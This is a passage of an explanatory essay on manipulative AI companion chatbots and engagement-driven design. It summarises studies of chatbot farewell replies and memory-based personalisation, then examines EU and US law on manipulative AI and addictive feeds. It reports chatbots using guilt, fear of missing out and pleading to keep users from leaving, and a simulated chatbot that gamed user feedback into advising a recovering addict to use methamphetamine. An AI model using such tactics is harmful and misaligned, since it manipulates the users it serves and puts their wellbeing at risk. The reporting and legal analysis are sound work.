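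People often say goodbye to these chatbots instead of just closing the app, which clearly signals to the software that they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and more often in longer conversations. The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app.

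A reply counted as manipulative if it used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. On average, 37.4 percent of replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose.

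Many of the replies appealed to guilt. About 34 percent of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 21 percent implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you". Another 16 percent played on fear of missing out by hinting at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. These three groups made up about 13, 8 and 6 percent of all replies from the five apps.

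The audit recorded what the apps' chatbots said but did not establish why they said it. A company might have trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, or the chatbot might have been imitating clingy characters from fiction, especially in apps where users can create their own characters. The cause matters for definitions of manipulation that require intent, but it matters less for deciding what the companies should do now, since Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can say goodbye without trying to keep the user talking.

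### How long people stayed, and what it could cost the firms

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two sets of results.

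| Chatbot's reply | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.2 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.6 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63.3 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55.1 | 1.5 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 1.0 | 47.9 |
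| Begs the user not to leave | 41.7 | 0.9 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. According to the paper's abstract, these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, which seems to refer to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose by a factor of about six at most, or 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the five. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person had said again that they wanted to leave. About 43 percent of the people had replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. An engagement metric would count all these replies as extra use.

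In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. The tactic therefore does not seem to depend on a strong attachment to the companion, and it may work on people who have only just installed the app.

Part of the effect may come from ordinary conversational habits, since the neutral reply closed the exchange while the others raised a question or demanded a response. Most people would ask "What is it?" if a friend said they had one more thing to say. A friendly reply ending with a harmless question, such as one about the user's evening plans, would have been a useful comparison. Participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger, so the results do not show whether these messages bring people back the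 next day.

The risk to companies depends heavily on the tactic. People who read the begging or arm-grabbing messages were much more likely to say they would quit, warn others about the app or hold its maker legally liable. The "one more thing" message did not significantly increase any of these, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. This weakens the case for relying on customers to punish manipulative apps, because a company that dropped the crude tactics that annoyed people would still keep the one that held users longest.

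### What memory adds

The companion in these experiments had talked with people for 15 minutes at most. A chatbot that remembers someone's divorce and their sister's name might seem much closer to them, and so have more influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in their five-day trial at Google DeepMind, in which people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as boundaries and showing affection. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's received no personal information.

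People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation made no detectable difference. In the control group, the average closeness score rose by about 0.6 points between the first and last sessions. The three groups' average scores over the whole trial differed by at most 0.06 points. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised.

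On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group. The gap was about as large as the rise in the control group's willingness over the rest of the trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But the memory chatbot had no stored memories yet. Its instructions to personalise, which the control chatbot lacked, may have changed its manner. The group with the questionnaire profile later partly caught up with the control group.

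After five days, participants in the trial were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people, but the questionnaire group did not show the same decline. The researchers suspect that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that remembers earlier conversations. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results cannot show what would have happened to people who used none.

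Memory may also have led people to reveal more. Over the five days, the number of opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that people shared about themselves rose in every group, but faster with the memory chatbot. Its users shared an average of 3.34 such details per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.052), and the researchers had not planned this analysis. People in the memory group did not report having more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

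A difference of 0.3 disclosures per conversation, if it lasted, would add up to about 110 a year for someone who had one conversation a day. Each disclosure can inform later predictions about the user. A user mentions that they are moving house, the chatbot remembers it and gives better advice, and they tell it more about the move. If the same memories help to select adverts, the company also learns when to show this person mattress adverts. The user might welcome both uses or only the advice, but anything they disclose to get the advice can then also be used to select adverts.

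The trial probably understates what a commercial system could do with such information. Akbulut and colleagues told their chatbots to use only what people had stated, and the chatbots were not selling anything. A company that sells adverts has good reason to infer what people have not said. None of these experiments combined memory, adverts and months of use, which is roughly what a regular user of ChatGPT's free plan may now have.

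## What the law forbids

Hiding an advert in an answer or pleading with a user to stay may meet a philosopher's definition of manipulation without being illegal. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulative AI, and other European rules cover the design of feeds and websites. In the United States, people who say a platform's design harmed them have sued the company that runs it.

### The European ban

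Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. National authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced such a fine.

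Legislators broadened Article 5(1)(a) before passing it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques and serious financial harm. By September 2026 Article 5 also covered AI-generated child abuse material, but the main conditions of the manipulation test had not changed. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* warns that the manipulation ban is much narrower than the phrase "manipulative AI" suggests.

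The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, list four conditions that must all hold for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply. Somebody must release or use an AI system, the system must use a forbidden technique, the technique must distort people's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act exempts research before a product's release, so it would not forbid experiments like the one that trained a chatbot on simulated users. It also exempts national security, which excludes much of what intelligence agencies do with personal data.

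**Technique.** Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances, and deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information. A technique can count even if the person knows about it but cannot resist it. On this point the Commission is closer to Ashton and Franklin than to Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation must be hidden.

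The Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission says that a system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate. The system may have learned to do so because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation is a way to game training on human feedback. "Merely incidental" behaviour does not count, provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

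**Distortion.** To be forbidden, the technique must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities need only prove that this is likely, not that it has already happened. They normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but when the manipulation is personalised they can consider its effect on a particular individual.

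Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. Bruises or temporary discomfort would not normally count as significant. Authorities also have to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

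Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerability, does not separately require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the people it protects may already find such decisions harder. But it protects only the groups it lists. Extreme poverty qualifies as a socio-economic situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. A chatbot that exploited a customer's loneliness to sell a mixer would therefore be prohibited only if it met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

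### A chatbot that misleads a vulnerable few

Suppose a company released a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which advised a man struggling to stay off methamphetamine to take a small hit. A relapse could cause significant harm. The technique is probably also of the kind the law forbids, since the chatbot learned to give such advice by gaming user feedback, almost exactly as the Commission describes.

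The company could reply that the behaviour was incidental and that it had filtered harmful conversations out of the training data. Filtering did not solve the problem in the simulation, so an authority would have to decide whether filtering is a good enough precaution and whether the company should have known it might fail. The company could also point to good scores on standard tests, but published research had already shown that such tests can miss the problem.

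Linking the technique to the man's decision is probably the hardest part. He already wanted the drug, so the company could argue that he would have taken it anyway. An authority could repeat the researchers' comparison by describing the same man to the chatbot twice, once as dependent and once as independent. This would show that the chatbot gave worse advice to dependent users, but not how many of them followed it. An experiment that randomly gave recovering addicts harmful advice would be unethical, so the authority would have to rely on chat logs and expert testimony.

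Even finding the pattern could be difficult. If 2 percent of users receive harmful advice, an inspector who reads one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13 percent chance of seeing none of it. If the inspector does see one or two bad replies, they might look like ordinary errors. The inspector would need to search specifically for conversations with dependent users.

Article 5(1)(b) would help in only some of these cases. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility or heavy reliance on a chatbot. Long-term addiction might count as a disability, and a gambler with heavy debts might qualify because of their economic situation, but each would require a legal judgment about the person's circumstances.

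### A hidden advert for a mattress

A chatbot uses a plainly deceptive technique if it recommends a mattress because the maker paid for the mention, then denies this when the user asks. This may also change the user's decision, if they take the recommendation for independent advice and would otherwise have chosen another brand. Tang and colleagues' experiment did not test whether such adverts change users' decisions.

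The ban would probably still not apply, because buying a slightly worse mattress is not a significant harm. The same technique could be illegal if the chatbot hid an advert for a ruinous loan.

Older European consumer law fills much of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase. It does not require significant harm, so the mattress advert could break the directive even though the AI Act permits it.

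### Slow changes and thinly spread harms

Critics say the AI Act's ban misses slow preference shifts because it requires a distorted decision followed by significant harm. Someone whose feed gradually gives them a taste for outrage may never make a single decision that an authority can point to, and they may like their new feed and see no harm in it. The Commission recognises, however, that psychological harm can build up over time and that impairment can affect how people form opinions. The ban could therefore cover a slow shift, but an authority would have to trace the shift to a forbidden technique and show that it caused significant harm.

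The shift in political opinions that X's ranked feed caused could matter in an election, but it would be hard to describe as a significant harm to any particular user.

Harm that is small for each person raises a similar problem. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective goodbye message kept people in the chat about 82 seconds longer than a polite one. If ten million people stayed that much longer every day, together they would lose about 26 years daily, but each would lose little more than eight hours a year. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case.

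Defenders of the narrow ban reply that a broader one would catch ordinary advertising. A successful advert leads some people to buy things they otherwise would not, and many adverts appeal to vanity or impatience. A ban on changing people's preferences would also threaten an app that helps smokers quit. According to the Act's recitals, common, legitimate practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves, and the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

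This is a good argument against imposing the Act's largest fines for minor manipulation, but a weak one against regulating it at all. European consumer law has banned misleading sales practices for two decades, even when they cause no significant harm, and ordinary advertising has continued.

### Addictive feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for users and society. The European Commission can therefore act against a risky design without proving that it changed a particular person's decision. This makes the DSA better suited than the AI Act to dealing with gradual effects on millions of users.

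In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission believes constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", which is close to the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent company's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

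In July the Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it turned to what TikTok's feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image after they interact with such videos. The Commission is concerned that repeated exposure could damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

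All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. The Commission also has to judge whether less risky designs would work. Turning off autoplay, for example, would interrupt impulsive viewing, but a recommender could still learn to show distressing videos to people who tend to watch them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The DSA also bans manipulative interfaces, but the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader rule in the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the rule would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A trader could break the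 rule without causing significant harm. The Commission could itself investigate widespread violations and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would also change how consumer law defines vulnerability. Besides age, disability and credulity, authorities could consider "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgement. This might protect people whose loneliness or recent bereavement makes them easy to exploit, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act excludes loneliness.

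Its rules on personalised advertising are more limited. They would ban adverts based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on advertising. A company could therefore still have some freedom to target adults at moments of weakness, if it avoided sensitive data and followed the general rules.

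Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. The switch would let people act on their stated preferences, but the default setting may matter more because so few users change their feed settings. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome parts of the proposal but think other parts need clearer wording or substantial improvement. They also question whether it would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

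None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member countries' governments still have to agree on a text. As proposed, the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force. The rules would concern consumers' economic behaviour, so a feed that changed political opinions without affecting what people bought or used might fall outside them.

### American trials over addictive design

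On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the verdict came a day after another in New Mexico. A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta had appealed by July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

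Other cases ended without a verdict. In July, a Florida teenager dropped a claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial over depression and eating disorders (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

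In the largest settlement, Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. That was about 8.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) put at $201 billion. The maximum fine under the AI Act would have been about $14 billion on the same revenue.

The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. Their investigation followed press reports that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. The Wall Street Journal published the first of these reports in 2021, based on leaked internal documents. At the trial, former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for their wellbeing. If people stepped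 away, he said of Meta, "they are not going to make any money". Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company's record on child safety.

This is evidence that Meta had warnings of harm while it pursued engagement, not that it wanted to cause harm. The settlement also ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify or a jury could decide between the two accounts.

Meta agreed to add daily time limits and pauses for children, stop push notifications during weekday school hours, check ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts. These changes would reduce teenagers' exposure to the feed, but the reported terms do not require Meta to stop using engagement as an objective, and most would not help adults.

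Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) criticises Meta for putting growth ahead of safety, but questions the celebration of the verdicts. In such cases, it is difficult to separate design from content. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs direct their claims at features such as infinite scroll. But infinite scroll keeps people watching only if it leads to posts they want to see, and a court that holds a company liable for the combination may in practice be regulating speech. Jurors also have to decide what caused one person's illness, which cannot be established by experiments that measure average effects across users.

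### Rules for companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must send reminders at least every three hours to take a break. The California law also lets people injured by a violation sue.

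Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act (DSA) directly forbids a chatbot from answering a goodbye by hinting at a secret. The AI Act would probably not protect an adult who stays another minute or two, unless the tactic contributed to serious dependence or another significant harm. The DSA's rules for platforms may not cover an app in which people talk only to a chatbot. The Digital Fairness Act might forbid the tactic without proof of significant harm. Authorities would still have to treat the chatbot's words as part of an online interface and show that they affected economic behaviour, such as continued use of a paid service.

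An American lawsuit could win compensation for someone the app had already injured, which the European fines would not provide. It could also force the company to hand over test results and internal messages, which could show whether the company had trained its chatbot to keep people from leaving.
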